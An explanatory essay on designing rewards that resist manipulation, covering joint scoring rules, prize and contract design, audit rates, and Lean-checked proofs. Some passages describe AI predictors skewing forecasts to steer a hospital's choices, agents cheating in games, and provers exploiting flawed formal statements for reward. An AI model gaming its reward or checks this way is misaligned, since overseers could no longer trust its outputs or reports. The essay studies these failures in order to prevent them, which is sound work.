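*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A predictor that maximizes its score will predict exactly 70% for these patients. They then get no extra care and 90% of them die, which is not far from the prediction.

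The hospital could ask for two predictions, one with extra care and one without, and score only the one for the treatment it chooses. But the outcome without extra care is easier to predict. An honest prediction of 90% without extra care scores −33 on average, while an honest prediction of 20% with it scores −50. The predictor therefore gains by falsely claiming that extra care would kill even more patients, so that the hospital doesn't provide it.

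Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and pays each its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose one predictor claims that 95% would die with extra care and a rival honestly says 20%. If the hospital acts on the most favourable prediction for each treatment, it gives the care. The first predictor then loses 191 on average and the rival gains 191. If both are honest, each expects zero whichever treatment the hospital chooses, so neither has a reason to steer the choice. Hudson proves that only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve this result. In toy-environment experiments, the competition also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned. The main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities and tries to beat the others, which might not hold for two copies of the same model.

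The competition does not protect against a predictor that can influence the world by means other than its predictions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* described a case in which everyone expects Bob to become president, but one predictor bribes him to drop out and then predicts that Alice will win. The reply was that this is true, but that predictive models, by default, can only make predictions.

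Subtracting a rival's score removes the reward for making the world predictable, but brings back the large reward for causing a rare event. As with the public forecast, if both predictors' honest forecast would be 1%, one that forces the event and says 99% beats the other by 460. The rule is therefore a poor choice for an AI agent with access to email and a bank account, though it suits a forecaster that can only talk.

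### Prizes without jumps

Sponsors offer prizes for results instead of forecasts, usually because they cannot watch the work. Economic theory then favours large rewards for the results that best reveal effort, and those results are often rare. Suppose a landowner pays a contractor to plant saplings and counts how many are alive a year later. Careful watering costs the contractor $900.

| Surviving saplings | Chance with watering | Chance without | Single large prize | Payment without jumps |
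|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 55% | $0 | $0 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 44% | $0 | $3,000 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 1% | $10,000 | $8,000 |

A count of 2,000 survivors is ten times as likely with watering as without, whereas a count of 1,000 is almost no evidence of how hard the contractor worked. A $10,000 prize for 2,000 survivors makes watering just worthwhile for the contractor, because watering raises the chance of winning from 1% to 10%. The prize costs the landowner $1,000 on average. A bonus for any count of 1,000 or more would have to be $6,000 to have the same effect, and would cost the landowner $3,600 on average.

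The cheap solution fails if the contractor can plant fresh saplings the night before the count. Saplings cost $5 each, so raising the count from 1,000 to 2,000 costs $5,000 and wins the $10,000 prize. The contractor then collects the prize 60% of the time, the landowner pays $6,000 on average, and five out of six winning counts are fake.

Robert Innes analysed a similar problem in *Limited Liability and Incentive Contracting with Ex-ante Action Choices* (1990). An entrepreneur raises money from an investor, who cannot observe how hard the entrepreneur works. If nobody can tamper with the profits, the best contract gives the investor everything when profits fall below some threshold and nothing when they reach it. With a threshold of 100, the entrepreneur gets nothing for a profit of 99 and 100 for a profit of 100. This gives the entrepreneur a strong reason to work hard, but also to cheat.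 If the profit is 99, the entrepreneur can secretly borrow 1, add it to the accounts, collect 100 and repay the loan, gaining 99.

To prevent this, the amount paid to the investor must never fall as profits rise, so that the entrepreneur never gains more than a dollar from an extra dollar of reported profit. Innes showed that the best contract of this kind is an ordinary loan. If the entrepreneur owes $60, a profit of $99 leaves $39 and a profit of $100 leaves $40, so the entrepreneur gains nothing by secretly adding $1 to the profit.

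The landowner can apply the same idea, and the last column of the table shows the cheapest payments that work. Planting another 1,000 saplings never earns the contractor more than the $5,000 it costs, so he has no reason to add any, and watering is still barely worthwhile. The landowner pays $2,300 on average, which is more than the $1,000 the single prize was supposed to cost but much less than the $6,000 it would actually cost. Payments for counts between those in the table can follow a straight line.

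If fresh saplings cost only $1 each, the landowner cannot remove the profit from topping up and still pay the contractor enough to make watering worthwhile. To keep topping up unprofitable, the two payments could be at most $1,000 and $2,000, and watering would then raise the contractor's average income by only $240. Insurance has the same problem, because payment limits that deter inflated claims also leave honest customers with less protection.

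Removing a jump in the payout could also help with some bets, such as the five-minute bitcoin contract. If the contract paid 50 cents when the price didn't change, plus one cent for each 0.01% rise or minus one cent for each 0.01% fall, pushing the price up by 0.03% would earn three cents instead of up to a full dollar. Dai and colleagues mention separate research on designing reference prices that resist manipulation, and the two approaches could be combined.

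These rules depend on a large fake taking more effort than a small one. The Colorado drought policies paid in proportion to the missing rain, so the payment didn't jump at the threshold. But a disc plough over a rain gauge blocks a month's rain as easily as a day's, so the farmers could fake a shortfall of any size with the same effort.

### When the result is only yes or no

Some rewards and contracts depend on an event with only two possible results, such as whether a conjecture is proved or someone resigns. The payment can't rise gradually between those results, so the sponsor can choose only the size of the difference in payment.

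Suppose an honest attempt costs h and succeeds with probability p, a fake costs c, and nobody checks. Honest people will try only if pR is at least h, so the reward must be at least h/p. Faking beats an honest attempt when

R − c > pR − h.

At the smallest reward that attracts honest attempts, the right-hand side is zero, and faking pays whenever c is less than h/p. A larger reward makes faking even more attractive. Since h/p is the average cost of getting one success through repeated honest attempts, an unchecked reward is safe only if a fake costs at least that much. If each attempt costs 200 and succeeds 1% of the time, a fake must cost at least 20,000.

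Very few fakes are that expensive. A sponsor may be able to reward something that varies by degree instead, such as the accuracy of a measurement or the size of an improvement, if it is a good enough guide to the real goal. Otherwise the only remedy is to check for fakes.

### How often to audit

Solving the condition for acting for the detection chance gives the smallest d that removes the profit from causing or faking the event:

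d ≥ ((1 − p)R − c)/(R + F).

For a reward of 10,000, a fake that costs 100, a penalty of 5,000 and a base chance of 1%, the chance of catching a fake must be at least 9,800/15,000, or about 0.65. If every audit is accurate, the sponsor has to audit about two thirds of reported successes.

That sounds expensive, but nobody needs to audit the failures. The table applies the same figures to 1,000 honest entrants.

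| Base chance p | Required detection chance | Honest successes | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 500 | 163 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 100 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 0.65 | 10 | 6 or 7 |
| 0.001 | 0.66 | 1 | fewer than 1 |

The required audit rate doubles as the event gets rarer, but the number of audits falls by far more. If each audit costs 500, the sponsor spends about 82,000 on audits when half of the entrants succeed and about 3,000 when one in a hundred does. Auditing all ten successes in the rarer case would cost 5,000. Rare successes are also the most likely to be fake, so the sponsor has less reason to save money by skipping promised audits than an insurer has with ordinary claims.

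For a bet at fair odds, the required chance of detection rises much further as the event gets rarer. On a stake of 100 with the same cost and penalty, it is zero when the event's probability is 50%, about 0.65 at 1% and above 0.99 at 0.01%.

Hanson's proposal to let investigators see who traded before a suspicious event is an audit of this kind, because it leaves everyone else alone. His blog post *Market Sabotage is Rare* mentions a 2010 case in which somebody bet against a European company's shares and poisoned its chief executive. The executive survived and the poisoner was caught. But the formula applies only if the check comes before the payment or the sponsor can get the money back.

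#### Audits that miss fakes or accuse honest winners

The detection chance d is the share of successes audited multiplied by the chance that an audit exposes a fake. If audits expose half of the fakes, auditing every success gives d = 0.5, below the required 0.65, so the sponsor has to raise the penalty from 5,000 to 9,600.

Audits can also condemn honest winners. This hardly weakens the deterrent when the event is rare, because honest entrants seldom win and so are seldom audited, but it makes large penalties hard to defend. Suppose there are ten honest successes and one fake, and an audit catches a fake 90% of the time but wrongly condemns an honest winner 5% of the time. On average, the audits condemn 0.9 cheats and 0.5 honest winners, so more than a third of those punished are innocent. With so few cases, a second, independent audit before any punishment would cost little.

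#### Penalties that nobody can collect

A penalty does not deter someone who cannot pay it or cannot be found. If F is zero, the required detection chance in the example rises from 0.65 to 0.98. The sponsor can make the penalty collectable by asking entrants for a deposit of 5,000, but an honest inventor without savings might then be unable to enter.

An AI agent owns nothing that a sponsor could take away. During training, a developer can subtract points for a detected cheat, so audits can change what the model learns. Once the agent is working for a customer, its largest penalty may be losing the reward for one task, and threats in the prompt hardly changed how often the agents in Roth and colleagues' games cheated. The company that runs the agent can pay a fine, and might then supervise it better. But for the agent itself, it seems safest to assume that the penalty F is zero. Then either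 the checks must catch nearly every fake or faking must be expensive. With a detection chance of 0.65 and no penalty, the cost of faking, c, would have to be 3,400 instead of 100.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a machine can easily check every success. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It therefore solved or made progress on about one problem in eleven.

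About 45% of the manuscripts, or some 325, came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can confirm that each step follows from the axioms, definitions or earlier results. Neither persuasive writing nor the author's reputation affects the result. To get a false theorem past the checker, an author would have to exploit a fault in the checking program.

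A more accurate checker helps most when successes are rarest. When a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a checker that wrongly accepts one attempt in a thousand leaves 99% of accepted answers wrong. If the checker wrongly accepts only one in a billion, the share falls to 0.01%. The number of failures also stops mattering. A checked proof is just as correct if the model failed on everything else, whereas a forecaster who publishes one brilliant prediction and hides 4,000 bad ones has shown very little.

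The other 55% of the manuscripts need human referees or a later translation into Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error. A proof checker would catch such an error at once if the faulty step were formalized, but a referee tired from reading a long proof might miss it.

The checker cannot decide whether the formal statement matches the question people wanted answered. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the formal statement fails to exclude zero, it is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the checker will correctly accept a one-line "disproof". A statement can also include a condition that nothing satisfies, and then any conclusion follows. An AI system that earns a reward for every accepted proof has reason to look for such mistakes, and on a hard problem they may be much easier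 to find than the real proof.

A mathematician therefore has to read the statement, the definitions it relies on and any axioms the author has added. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, which may be hundreds of times as long. It is safest to settle the statement before anyone attempts the problem, and to have it checked by someone who does not stand to collect the reward. People also have to judge whether the result is new and whether it matters, so a sponsor who pays a flat fee for each checked theorem can expect many that are correct but worthless.
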